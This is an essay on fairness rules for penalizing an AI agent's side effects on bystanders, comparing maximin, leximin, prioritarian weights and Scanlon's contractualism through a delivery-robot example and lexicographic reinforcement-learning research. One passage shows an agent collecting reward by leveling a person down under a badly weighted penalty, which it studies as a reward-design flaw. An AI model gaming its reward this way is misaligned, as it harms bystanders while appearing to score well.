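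Barrett's main argument is another reason not to treat maximin as a moderate form of egalitarianism. Defenders of maximin often present it as a way to balance equality against efficiency, and they have derived it from conditions that look weak. Barrett argues that each of these proofs becomes an impossibility result once we add a formal property that any reasonable idea of equality must have. There may be other grounds for maximin, such as the complaint of the person who suffers most, but a designer who only wants some equality and some efficiency has no known argument for it.

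### Temkin's reply

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin defends the view that equality is valuable in itself. He thinks the objection gets most of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, according to which one situation can't be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for someone. If the Slogan is true, equality that benefits nobody can't be good in any way. Temkin argues that the Slogan is false.

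One of his counterexamples comes from Parfit. A generation can use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve the resources and have children a few years later. If they wait, different children will be born. The children born now would have harder lives than the later children. The wasteful policy makes nobody worse off, because the children born now would otherwise not exist, yet most people think it is the worse policy.

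Temkin's other main case concerns an afterlife in which saints fare better than sinners, as they deserve. Suppose the sinners' lives improve until they fare better than the saints, whose lives stay the same. No one is worse off, but Temkin thinks the outcome is worse because it is less just. The economist and philosopher John Broome replied that it is worse for the saints, who suffer an injustice. Temkin asks us to imagine that the saints live in a separate heaven and have never heard of the sinners. He can't see how their lives would then be any worse.

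If Temkin is right, strong Pareto is less secure than it looks. He thinks economists' conviction that we should always help some people when it harms no one gets much of its force from the Slogan. His argument does not help maximin, which was criticized for failing to satisfy strong Pareto, because his counterexamples depend on what people deserve and on who gets to exist, and neither is at issue in the lane. Even someone who values equality for its own sake has to weigh the more equal distribution on route 2 against 18 lost minutes, as Temkin would. He accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some are, but he denies that this is a reason to blind anyone, because equality is only one of the things that matter.

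Temkin's reply helps defend a penalty that includes equality, such as the sum of the losses plus their spread, but not one that depends only on the worst loss. He says the main lesson of the objection is to be a pluralist about morality, and a maximin penalty rests on a single consideration.

Writing two decades later, Parfit (2012) denies in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that his objection depends on the Slogan. Someone can believe that it is good to keep a promise, or to punish a wrongdoer who deserves it, even when nobody benefits, and still see nothing good in a misfortune that leaves everyone equally badly off. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* also looks for a narrower principle that would rule out the value of equality without ruling out every ideal that isn't about benefits to people. Parfit concedes that the objection isn't decisive. He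 says it has considerable force, but it isn't absurd to claim that the leveled-down outcome is better in one way.

This is a fair assessment, and it leaves open a philosophical question that a designer doesn't have to settle. Parfit and Temkin disagree about whether the equality on route 2 has any value, but they agree that inflicting the extra losses would be worse overall. The fault in the maximin penalty is that it ignores those losses, and neither philosopher defends ignoring them.

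### Priority for the worse-off

Parfit's alternative to valuing equality is the priority view, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, whether or not anyone else is better off. He compares this to being at high altitude, where climbers find it hard to breathe because they are high up and would find it just as hard if nobody were below them.

Parfit uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines a family with one healthy child and one child with a painful disability. In Parfit's figures, moving to the city would put the healthy child at 20 and the other at 10, while moving to the suburbs would put them at 25 and 9. The suburbs have the higher total, 34 to 30. Maximin favors the city because the worse-off child would be at 10 rather than 9, and someone who cares only about equality would also choose the city. On the priority view, the family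 should choose the city if a unit of benefit to the disabled child counts more than five times as much as a unit to the healthy child.

In cases like this, maximin, equality and a strong priority for the worse-off all recommend the same choice. They differ when the worst-off person can't gain. On the priority view, a loss to a better-off person still counts, so leveling down is never an improvement. Parfit notes that this view can't conflict with what he calls the Principle of Personal Good, which is close to strong Pareto. If an act is better for some people and worse for nobody, it must also produce a larger total of weighted benefits.

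On the priority view, the robot would take route 1, as long as the minutes that B and C lose have any appreciable weight. But the robot would need to know how well off each bystander is, because a lost minute counts for more when the person is already badly off, and this would be hard for a delivery robot to find out. If everyone starts equally well off, the robot only needs to count each further minute a person loses for more than the one before.

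### Is the priority view exposed too?

Ingmar Persson argues that leveling down is as much of a problem for the priority view as for egalitarianism. Temkin gives one version of Persson's argument. Suppose we can give the same benefit to either a better-off or a worse-off person. Most supporters of the priority view think the outcome is better if the worse-off person gets it. So they judge outcomes by something besides how much people benefit, which is the kind of thinking the leveling-down objection was supposed to rule out.

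Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, discusses another version of the objection, which concerns averages. Suppose each unit of welfare counts double up to level 10 and once above that. With one person at 10 and another at 20, there are 30 units with a total moral value of 20 + 30 = 50, or 1.67 per unit. If the second person drops to 10, there are 20 units with a total value of 40, or 2 per unit. The average moral value rises because the lost units were the least valuable.

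Weber replies that supporters of the priority view care about the total, which has fallen from 50 to 40. Leveling down might also raise people's average height, but nobody would count that in its favor. Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, says Persson's argument assumes that anyone indifferent to the average must also be indifferent to the total. Persson replied in *Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare Diffusion* (2011) that he doesn't find the leveling-down objection serious anyway and thinks the priority view faces worse ones. Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, also argues that the priority view is exposed to the objection, because anyone who accepts the view must agree that the leveled-down outcome is better in respect of equality. Weber answers that the priority view doesn't value equality.

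Weber is right about the averages, so Persson's argument gives a designer no reason to avoid a priority-weighted penalty, though it does give a reason not to base one on the average value per unit of welfare.

Weber's own warning, which is more useful in practice, is that the priority view avoids leveling down only if the weights apply to each unit of welfare separately. Suppose a designer credits gains as well as penalizing losses, and multiplies each person's whole change by a weight based on their starting level: 1 at level 20, 3 at level 10 and 4 at level 5. Three people start at (20, 10, 10).

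| Step | New levels | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 5, 20) | −10 × 1 − 5 × 3 + 10 × 3 = +5 |
| 2 | (10, 10, 10) | +5 × 4 − 10 × 1 = +10 |

The agent collects 15 points in two steps. The first person has lost 10, and the other two are back where they started, so the agent has earned a reward for leveling down. If, for example, each unit above level 10 had a weight of 1 and each unit below it a weight of 3, the steps would score −15 and +5. The total of −10 equals the first person's loss and would be the same by any other path.

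Uncertainty causes a further difficulty, which Parfit credits to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. One of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at level 10 and the other is at 80, and each is equally likely to be the one at 10. We can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or whoever is at 80 to 91. Each man's expected level is 50 under the first option and 50.5 under the second, so helping the well-off man is better for both in expectation. On the priority view we should still help the man at 10, and Parfit accepts this because the alternative is certain to leave somebody at 10. A robot that doesn't know which household on its route is struggling would face the same choice, and with a priority-weighted penalty it would sometimes pick the plan that is worse in expectation for every bystander.

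## Leximin, which compares the next-worst loss when the worst are equal

Leximin removes the fault that sent the delivery robot down the lane, because a tie between the largest losses doesn't end the comparison. On the two routes it works like this:

| Step | Route 1 | Route 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the losses, largest first | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 9, 9) | |
| Compare the largest | 10 | 10 | Tie, so go on |
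| Compare the second largest | 0 | 9 | Route 1 is better |

The 9 minutes that a neighbor loses on route 2 decide the matter.

Leximin also takes some account of how many people suffer the largest loss. Suppose the robot can delay one of five neighbors by 10 minutes, or all five by 10 minutes each. Maximin gives both plans a penalty of 10. Leximin compares (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) with (10, 10, 10, 10, 10) and ranks the first plan higher because its second entry is smaller. If the second plan delayed all five by 9.99 minutes, the order would reverse, because 9.99 is less than 10 and the remaining entries would not matter. Four people would then lose almost ten minutes each so that the fifth could be delayed 0.6 seconds less. Leximin therefore neglects many slightly smaller losses, just as maximin does.

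Leximin also works on other lists of numbers. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses it to choose between prediction models whose worst-served groups do equally well, and notes that the right list to compare, such as utilities or relative improvements, depends on the underlying idea of fairness. For bystanders, the list could contain losses, levels or regrets. Losses and regrets give the same answer on the two routes.

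### The theorem behind leximin

In the 1970s the economist Peter Hammond showed that any rule that ranks every pair of outcomes without cycles and meets three further conditions must be leximin.

One condition is strong Pareto, which requires the robot to rank (10, 0, 0) above (10, 9, 9). Another is anonymity, under which it doesn't matter who bears which loss. The lists (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) are equally good, so a rule may sort the losses without recording who bears them.

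The remaining condition, Hammond equity, accounts for most of leximin's priority for the worse-off. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) defines it formally. If two outcomes differ for only two people, and one outcome is better for the worse-off person and worse for the other but still leaves the worse-off person behind, that outcome is at least as good, however much the better-off person gives up. A change from losses of (10, 0) minutes to losses of (9.99, 9.98) minutes therefore counts as no worse, although one person loses only 0.01 minutes less and the other loses 9.98 minutes more.

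The reversal with the five neighbors follows from these conditions in a few steps:

| Losses of the five neighbors | Why this is at least as good as the row above |
|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) | |
| (9.998, 9.991, 0, 0, 0) | Hammond equity |
| (9.996, 9.991, 9.991, 0, 0) | Hammond equity |
| (9.994, 9.991, 9.991, 9.991, 0) | Hammond equity |
| (9.992, 9.991, 9.991, 9.991, 9.991) | Hammond equity |
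| (9.99, 9.99, 9.99, 9.99, 9.99) | Everyone loses less |

In each of the first four changes, the first neighbor saves 0.002 minutes and someone else loses almost ten minutes. Anyone who accepts every row has to accept that the last row is better than the first.

A milder condition is the Pigou–Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. It covers only transfers in which one person gains exactly what the other gives up, as in a change from (10, 0) to (7, 3), and it counts such a change as an improvement. The three rules compare as follows:

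| Condition | Summed | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong Pareto | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hammond equity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pigou–Dalton | No | No | Yes |

If one person's loss falls by the same amount that another's rises, the summed penalty doesn't change. The maximin penalty also stays the same whenever a third person has a larger loss than either of them.

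According to *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), Hammond equity generalizes and strengthens a "Weak Equity Axiom" that Sen suggested in 1973. A designer can object to the strengthening. Many people would prefer (7, 3) to (10, 0) but not (9.99, 9.98) to (10, 0), and by the theorem they can't be using leximin.

In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers derived leximin without assuming Hammond equity. They instead assumed separability, which maximin violated in the lane, and allowed a rule to use only information about who is worse off than whom, not by how much. With strong Pareto and anonymity, these conditions leave only leximin and its mirror image, which puts the best-off person first. A very weak preference for equality rules out the mirror image. The argument is persuasive if nobody can compare the sizes of different people's losses. A delivery robot that counts minutes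 can make that comparison, and if its designer lets it do so, this theorem gives the designer no reason to choose leximin.

### Where the task reward enters

Leximin gives a ranking instead of a penalty, so the designer has to decide where to include the task reward. There are three natural places, and the robot behaves differently with each. In the example, the robot can now also stay at the depot, which has a task reward of 0 and causes no losses.

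| Arrangement | Depot | Route 1 | Route 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses first, reward breaks ties | (0, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 9, 9) | Depot |
| Reward minus each person's loss | (0, 0, 0) | (−5, 5, 5) | (−4.9, −3.9, −3.9) | Depot; route 2 if it must deliver |
| Least bad losses among plans with a reward of at least 5 | Ruled out | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 9, 9) | Route 1 |

If avoiding losses always takes priority over the task, an agent that has the option of doing nothing will do nothing unless it can finish the task without making anyone worse off. It would not deliver a parcel if doing so delayed one person by a second, however much the customer needed it.

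In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) trained agents to minimize a cost and to use a reward only to choose among policies that did equally well on cost. On one large board, the agent earned a reward for reaching a goal quickly and incurred a cost for entering unsafe squares, and each step had a 10% chance of being in a random direction. The agent built on Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action, was the safest of those compared but earned no reward at all. Skalse and colleagues don't explain this result, but a random move could probably land the agent on an unsafe square during almost any trip. Two of their other agents were less cautious and earned the most reward, while being about as safe as most rivals.

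The opposite happened in a simulated road junction with dense traffic. No agent learned to collide less often than one that acted at random, so the lexicographic agents went on to improve their reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. That description doesn't obviously hold for the other drivers, because an agent that can't reduce the harm has the same reason to pursue reward as one that has reduced it as far as possible.

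If leximin ranks the reward minus each person's loss, the agent no longer has this reason to stay idle. With task rewards 10 points higher, the depot would score (0, 0, 0), route 1 (5, 15, 15) and route 2 (5.1, 6.1, 6.1), so the robot would choose to deliver. But it would take route 2, because that route's extra 0.1 of reward also raises A's entry. This breaks the tie for the worst score, so leximin never compares the next-worst. As with the maximin penalty, raising the penalty weight doesn't help.

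The arrangement that works is to set a minimum task reward, discard the plans that fall short, and choose the leximin-best plan among the rest. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) generalizes this. The designer ranks the objectives by importance and sets a threshold for each except the last, and any value above its threshold counts as equal to it. With a reward threshold of 5, rewards of 5 and 5.1 count as equal, and the robot then compares losses.

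The threshold has to be right, though. At 5.05 only route 2 qualifies. At 6 no route does, and by Tercan and Prabhu's definition the robot then chooses the route with the higher reward, so it again blocks the lane. If the robot can reach the threshold, it will deliver even when every route delays somebody by a thousand minutes, because staying at the depot never qualifies. A designer would want to add a limit on the largest loss, above which the robot stops and asks a person.

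Some designers instead set a slack, which is how far a plan may fall short of the best one. Tercan and Prabhu explain the difference with a trip, where a threshold means arriving within 30 minutes and a slack means taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible trip. A slack of 5% also gives route 1, since 5 is within 5% of 5.1. But if a shortcut across a playground earned 8 points, the slack would rule out every plan below 7.6, and the robot would cross the playground whatever that did to the children there. A fixed threshold of 5 would leave the robot on route 1.

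### Why one number can't stand for leximin

When losses can take any value, no penalty formula always gives the smaller number to whichever of two lists of losses leximin ranks higher, even when only two people are affected.

If a loss can be any real number from 0 to 10, no penalty can give each pair of losses a single number that ranks the pairs as leximin does. Suppose a penalty P did. For any loss x above 0, the pair (x, 0) is better than (x, x), so P(x, 0) is smaller than P(x, x), and there is an interval between the two numbers. For any larger loss y, (y, 0) is worse than (x, x), so the interval for y lies entirely above the interval for x. Since no two intervals overlap, each contains a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers) that no other interval contains. Every loss between 0 and 10 would then have its own fraction, which is impossible because all the fractions can be numbered 1, 2,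 3 and so on, while the losses can't.

Chen and Hooker describe two ways of building a measure of social welfare into machine learning. One is to train a model on its usual error minus a multiple of the welfare score. Leximin doesn't fit this method because it ranks outcomes without scoring them. The other is to train the model only to predict what each decision would do, and to choose the decision afterwards. Leximin fits this method because choosing requires only a ranking.

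If losses are whole numbers, a formula does exist. For n people it is

P = (n + 1)^L₁ + (n + 1)^L₂ + … + (n + 1)^Lₙ

One person with a loss of 10 then adds more to the penalty than n people with losses of 9 combined, because n × (n + 1)⁹ is less than (n + 1)¹⁰. The base is 4 for the robot's three neighbors. The penalty is 4¹⁰ + 1 + 1 = 1,048,578 for route 1 and 4¹⁰ + 4⁹ + 4⁹ = 1,572,864 for route 2, so route 1 is better, as leximin requires.

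For 1,000 people and a loss of 10 minutes, the penalty is 1,001¹⁰, or about 10³⁰. Computers usually store such numbers to about 16 significant digits, so anything smaller than roughly 10¹⁴ is lost in rounding. A person who loses 4 minutes adds only about 10¹², which would not change the total. In the shorter number format common in neural networks, which keeps about 7 digits, even a loss of 7 minutes would be rounded away. Although the formula is leximin, the computed penalty would be closer to maximin.

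Subtracting this penalty from the task reward also brings back the question of where the reward enters. With the original rewards of 5 and 5.1, the robot delivers and keeps out of the lane if the penalty weight is between about 0.19 and 4.8 millionths. With a lower weight it uses the lane, and with a higher one it stays at the depot. If A lost 13 minutes instead of 10, the upper limit would drop to about 0.07 millionths, and no weight would make the robot both deliver and keep out of the lane.

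Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, mention another formula, the ordered weighted average, which works when any two distinct possible values differ by some minimum amount. It sorts the losses from largest to smallest and gives each a much greater weight than the next. For three people with whole-number losses up to 10, weights of 121, 11 and 1 are enough, and the routes score 1,210 and 1,318. The largest weight grows with the number of people, and for 1,000 people it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

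Such a formula is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system that trains a language model to generate scientific ideas, uses a single reward that is meant to put five primary criteria, such as feasibility, before four secondary ones. Each criterion gets a yes or a no. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise the reward is the number it meets out of all nine, which is supposed to help early in training. If a yes counts as 1, an idea that meets all five primary criteria earns 5, while an idea that meets only three of them and all four secondary ones earns 7. Giving 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one would have kept the intended order.

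### Near ties

Leximin considers the next-worst loss only when the worst losses tie, and an agent that estimates losses from experience hardly ever finds an exact tie. Suppose the robot estimates A's loss at 10.02 minutes on route 1 and 9.98 on route 2. Leximin then picks route 2 without comparing the losses of B and C, even though the 2.4-second difference is probably noise.

Designers therefore add a tolerance and treat values that differ by less than this as equal. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) describes a household robot whose most important objective was to monitor something, with a less important one of avoiding a certain region. With no tolerance on monitoring, the robot accepted the penalty for not avoiding the region, but with some tolerance it went around the region on its way to the goal.

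A tolerance allows the more important objective to get worse. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) tested a robot with an arm on a moving base, giving priority to the arm's accuracy. Raising the tolerance from 1 millimeter to 1 centimeter could improve the base's tracking but made the arm less accurate for short periods. For bystanders, a tolerance of one minute means that the person with the largest loss may lose up to a minute more so that others lose less. That may be reasonable, but the designer has to choose the figure. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) calls the need to set this threshold the main disadvantage of lexicographic methods. It also argues that people find an order of priority easier to justify than weights such as 0.8 and 0.2, which is fair, but a tolerance is as hard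 to justify as a weight.

A tolerance also damages the ranking itself. Take three plans for two bystanders, with a tolerance of 1:

| Plan | Largest loss | Second-largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8.4 | 8 |
| Y | 9.2 | 5 |
| Z | 10 | 1 |

The largest losses of X and Y differ by 0.8, which counts as a tie, so the next-worst losses decide, and Y is better because 5 is less than 8. Y and Z also tie on the largest loss, and Z is better than Y on the next-worst. But the largest losses of X and Z differ by 1.6, which is not a tie, so X is better than Z. The comparisons form a cycle, so whichever plan the agent picks, another is better.

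Filtering in stages avoids the circle. The agent first finds the plan whose largest loss is smallest, which is X at 8.4. It keeps every plan whose largest loss is within 1 of that, which leaves X and Y, and picks Y because its second-largest loss is lower. But if a closed road makes X impossible, the smallest largest loss becomes Y's 9.2, so the agent keeps Y and Z and picks Z. Losing a plan it would not have chosen makes the agent switch from Y to Z. The robot that measured regret had a similar problem when a third route became available. One such switch hurts nobody badly, but a designer who tests the agent only with all roads open will not learn how it behaves when one is closed.

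Hartman and colleagues look for a version of leximin that tolerates some error but keeps its logic, and they show why two natural attempts fail. They work with utilities, so the smallest value comes first. Suppose the leximin-best option is (1, 2, 3) and a 10% error is acceptable. The first attempt accepts any option whose entries are each at least 90% of the best option's, so (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) qualifies. But there might also be an option with (0.9, 1000, 1000), and (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) is terrible by comparison. The second attempt requires 90% of the best second entry that is possible once the smallest has dropped to 0.9. That is at least 900, so (1, 2, 3), the exact leximin choice, no longer qualifies.

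Their own definition is more cautious. Put in terms of losses, one plan beats another only if it is better by more than the tolerance at some entry and no worse at any larger entry. A plan is acceptable if no other plan beats it. Of the three plans above, X beats Z and no other pair has a winner, so X and Y are acceptable and there is no cycle. However, this definition leaves many plans unranked against each other, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

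In the lane example, the task reward is likely to decide between the acceptable routes, which is a problem. With estimates of 10.02 and 9.98, route 1 has a slightly larger worst loss, so it can't beat route 2, even though it would spare B and C 9 minutes each. Both routes are acceptable, and the extra 0.1 of reward sends the robot down the lane. Filtering in stages treats 10.02 and 9.98 as tied and picks route 1. The definition from Hartman and colleagues always keeps the exact leximin choice acceptable, as they intended. A designer who distrusts the estimates needs a rule that can overturn the exact choice when the margin is tiny, so filtering in stages suits that designer better, despite its sensitivity to closed roads.

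### Computing a leximin plan

An agent that plans with a known model of the world can find a leximin plan by solving one problem per bystander, starting with the largest loss. In some settings, such as assigning papers to referees, finding an exact leximin solution is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case.

Small errors in solving these intermediate problems can keep one common method from finishing. In each round, the method looks for people who can't do better unless someone else does worse, fixes their values, and continues with the rest. Hartman and colleagues give an example in which two people share one unit, so the best division is (0.5, 0.5). If the solver returns 0.49 instead of 0.5, each person could still get 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the method finds nobody to fix and may never stop.

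They prove that a different method, published by Ogryczak and Śliwiński in 2006, always stops and gives a result almost as accurate as the solver. It considers the smallest value, then the sum of the smallest two, then the sum of the smallest three, and so on. If the solver always achieves at least 90% of the best value, the final plan is leximin-optimal to within about 89%, however many people there are. If the solver is instead off by a fixed amount, the final plan is off by at most that amount.

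A solver that sometimes fails is a greater worry. If it succeeds with probability p in each round, independently of the others, then all n rounds succeed with probability pⁿ. With 1,000 bystanders, one per round, a solver that works 99% of the time gets through every round with a probability of about 0.004%. Running the solver several times in each round and keeping the best result fixes this but takes more computing.

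### Agents that learn in order of priority

Skalse and colleagues put staged filtering inside the learning process, for agents that learn by trial and error and so have no list of plans to sort. Their agent estimates future reward separately for each objective. In each situation it keeps the actions that come within a tolerance of the best for the most important objective, filters those by the next objective, and picks at random from what is left. It updates its estimates on the assumption that it will filter its later choices the same way.

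Skalse and colleagues prove that such an agent ends up with a lexicographically optimal policy under several conditions, including that it keeps trying every action in every situation and that the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. They call the tolerance condition quite strong and say that in general nobody can know this smallest difference beforehand. Read literally, the condition also rules out exact ties, the only cases where a less important objective matters, so it presumably refers to actions whose values differ.

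For larger tolerances they have a weaker guarantee, which covers only the two most important objectives. In the long run, the agent falls short on each by at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 that is 100 times the tolerance, so if a designer allows one minute of slack per decision, a bystander could lose 100 minutes more than necessary. The third-worst-off bystander gets no guarantee. In their tests on randomly generated problems, learning time rose more slowly than the number of objectives.

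Leximin differs from lexicographic reinforcement learning, in which the designer fixes the order of objectives beforehand, for example putting collision avoidance before traffic rules. Leximin compares the largest loss first, whoever bears it, and that may be A on one route and B on another. If a designer listed A, B and C as objectives in that order, the agent would spare A one minute however much B and C lost.

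The objectives would have to be the largest loss, the second-largest loss and so on, and these don't add up over time as rewards do. If A loses 5 minutes at one step and B loses 5 at the next, the largest losses at each step add up to 10, but nobody has lost more than 5. An agent could instead predict each person's total loss separately and sort the totals before acting, but it would also have to remember what each person has already lost. Tercan and Prabhu report that earlier researchers found this weakness in thresholded Q-learning, which goes wrong when rewards arrive along the way because it ignores those the agent has already received.

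Tercan and Prabhu then found a failure in a small maze, where an agent has to reach a goal and, as a secondary objective, avoid bad tiles on the way. The agent receives its reward only at the goal, and the threshold equals that reward. With discounting, a reward several steps away is worth less than the threshold, so only the last step into the goal qualifies. Everywhere else the agent is still trying to satisfy the first objective, and it ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal reachable has the full value, so all actions qualify and nothing makes the agent go to the goal. Requiring the delivery robot to earn a minimum task reward and then spare bystanders has the same structure, although this arrangement worked on a table of two routes.

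Their remedy adjusts the agent's policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. At each update, the algorithm finds the change that would most improve the most important objective still below its threshold. It then turns that change until it points close enough to the directions that improve the more important objectives. They trained the agent ten times from different random starting points, and the results were modest for a maze of a few squares. When avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, seven of the ten agents succeeded in at least 90% of test runs. When reaching the goal came first, as it would for a delivery robot, only four did.

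*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the newest method, learns from recorded data instead of live trials, which matters when a mistake during training could injure someone. It first trains a policy to keep a safety cost as low as possible, then fine-tunes it for task reward. During fine-tuning, a penalty on the cost grows when the cost exceeds a budget and shrinks toward zero when the cost is under it. A version for several costs handles them one at a time in order of importance. The team reports fewer safety violations and better task performance than earlier methods on benchmark tasks that include driving.

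They also calculate how much data is enough. The amount grows with the square of the accuracy the designer wants, so halving the permitted error takes four times as much data. It also grows with the fourth power of the length of the task. Each additional loss adds a stage, and in the worst case the data needed rises in proportion to the number of stages. One stage for each of 1,000 bystanders could therefore require a lot of data.

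The budget matters more for the robot. If the budget limits the largest loss to 10 minutes, both routes stay within it, so the penalty fades and the robot earns its extra 0.1 by taking the lane. A separate budget for each bystander would prevent this, but the designer would have to know beforehand that A must lose 10 minutes and that B and C need not lose any. A strict order does not require this knowledge, which Skalse and colleagues count as an advantage.

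## Scanlon's transmitter room, and sparing one person at many people's expense

Leximin ranks the delivery robot's routes correctly because their largest losses tie. When the largest losses differ, leximin agrees with maximin, however many people bear the smaller losses. The best-known case for ignoring numbers in this way is in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*.

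### A worker and a football match

In Scanlon's example, equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm, crushing his hand, and keeps giving him very painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has another hour to run. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him now, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post from that year's tournament, doubted that this is a common moral conviction.

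A side-effect penalty matches Scanlon's verdict only if the designer measures losses from before the accident. Jones then has a large loss and each viewer a small one, so a maximin agent switches off the transmitter. If the designer instead measures losses against what would happen if the agent did nothing, Jones loses nothing when the agent leaves him there, because he would be getting shocks anyway. But switching off the transmitter makes every viewer miss part of the match. Doing nothing therefore has a penalty of zero, and both a maximin agent and one that sums losses leave the transmitter on until the match ends.

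To set the baseline aside, suppose an agent's task is bound to harm somebody, and the agent can choose among three ways of doing it that earn the same reward. The figures are invented.

| Option | Total loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| One person loses 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 people lose 9 each | 900 | 9 |
| 1,000 people lose 1 each | 1,000 | 1 |

The summed penalty ranks a single loss of 10 best, 100 losses of 9 next and 1,000 losses of 1 worst, and maximin and leximin reverse that order. If 10 stands for an hour of electric shocks and 1 for a quarter of an hour of missed football, most of us can easily accept that 1,000 people should miss some football to spare one person the shocks. It is much harder to accept that 100 people should suffer shocks nine-tenths as bad so that one person can avoid slightly worse ones. The philosopher Geoff Keeling objects on similar grounds to self-driving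 cars that minimize the worst harm. Someone who has both reactions would rank the 1,000 small losses best, the single loss of 10 next and the 100 losses of 9 worst, and none of the three rules gives that order.

The maximin penalty does depend on how much the one person gains. With a penalty weight of β, the agent would give up as much as 9β of task reward to replace that person's loss of 10 with losses of 1 for many people, but no more than β to replace it with losses of 9. These limits are the same whether 100 people or 100 million bear the smaller losses.

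The right choice also depends on what the figures measure. If they are minutes of delay, maximin makes 1,000 people wait a minute each to save one person ten minutes. The 1,000 people lose nearly 17 hours between them, and few of us would make that trade. Agents that book rooms and deliver parcels mostly cause losses of this kind, so the transmitter room is a poor guide to how they should behave.

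### Why some philosophers refuse to add losses

In a 1977 paper, *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek imagined that one person needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would flip a coin to give all six the same chance. He pointed out that nobody suffers the total of several people's losses. Many people's mild headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine, so he saw no larger harm to prevent.

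This is a good reason to doubt that a total measures something bad in itself, but it doesn't lead to maximin. With one death on one side and five on the other, the largest losses tie, so a maximin agent would choose whom to save based on the task reward. Taurek also lets people put their own smaller loss ahead of a stranger's larger one, within limits. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) explain that he thinks a third party may take up the viewpoint of anyone involved. On this view, an agent might be free to spare the 100 people their losses of 9, because each of them could permissibly have put their own loss first.

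Scanlon's own argument comes closer to maximin. He holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. People can reject a principle only because of how it would affect their own lives, so the viewers can't pool their complaints. In the 1998 version, we compare the strongest objection on each side. Jones's objection to an hour of shocks is stronger than any viewer's objection to missing part of a match, so the rescuers can justify their choice to each viewer.

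Even this version would not send the delivery robot down the lane. A loses 10 minutes on both routes, so A has no reason to object to one more than the other. B and C can object to route 2, and the only objection to route 1 comes from whoever would have gained from a slightly faster delivery. Comparing objections therefore amounts to minimizing the largest regret, at least when there are two options. It does not support penalizing the largest loss when that loss is unavoidable.

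The 100 losses of 9 are still a problem. Each of the 100 people has a slightly weaker objection than the person who would lose 10, so the comparison favors that one person. In *Responses* (2017), Derek Parfit objects to this with a case in which doctors can give either one person twenty more years of life or a thousand other people five more years each. He argues that the thousand could reasonably reject a principle that favored the one person, because together they would miss out on 5,000 years.

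### Scanlon's change of mind

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon calls his ban on adding up different people's losses a mistake. He had already seen that it conflicts with common sense, since it gives a rescuer in a boat no reason to save five strangers on one rock instead of one stranger on another. He now thinks it also conflicts with his own theory, which is supposed to take everyone's reasons into account.

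In his repair, each person adds up the reasons within their own deliberation. A father who wants to stay late to work on a paper may have two reasons to go home, because his wife would like help with a project and his daughter would like him to hear her music practice. These reasons add up for him although they concern different people. Similarly, the stranger alone on a rock has to consider all five of the others before rejecting a principle that would save them. One of the five has a reason to live that counterbalances the stranger's own, and nothing counterbalances the reasons of the other four. The stranger's objection is therefore insufficient, and the rescuer may save the five.

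Showing that the rescuer must save the larger group takes another step. Suppose that W, X, Y and Z are on one rock and A, B and C are on the other. W can't cite the deaths of X, Y and Z as a personal complaint. But if W rejects a principle that lets the rescuer save the smaller group, A, B and C die while X, Y and Z live, so their reasons balance each other. No opposing reason is then left to balance W's own reason to live, and the same goes for X, Y and Z.

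This reasoning covers only losses of equal size. To extend it to unequal losses, we would need to know, for instance, how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death, and Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of this. If two losses of 9 were enough to counterbalance a loss of 10, each of the 100 people could reasonably reject a principle that made them all suffer to spare one, so his revised view would reject maximin's choice.

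In the transmitter room case, Scanlon now relies on relevance, the idea that reasons add up only if they bear on the decision at hand. He first supposes that the television company has promised its viewers an uninterrupted match, perhaps for money. Jones's pain is clearly a sufficient reason to break that promise, so the company has no obligations left to add up. Scanlon argues that if even a promised match can't justify leaving Jones in pain, neither can the passing enjoyment of strangers who were promised nothing. But the number of viewers does matter when the company schedules routine maintenance, which it should do when few people are watching.

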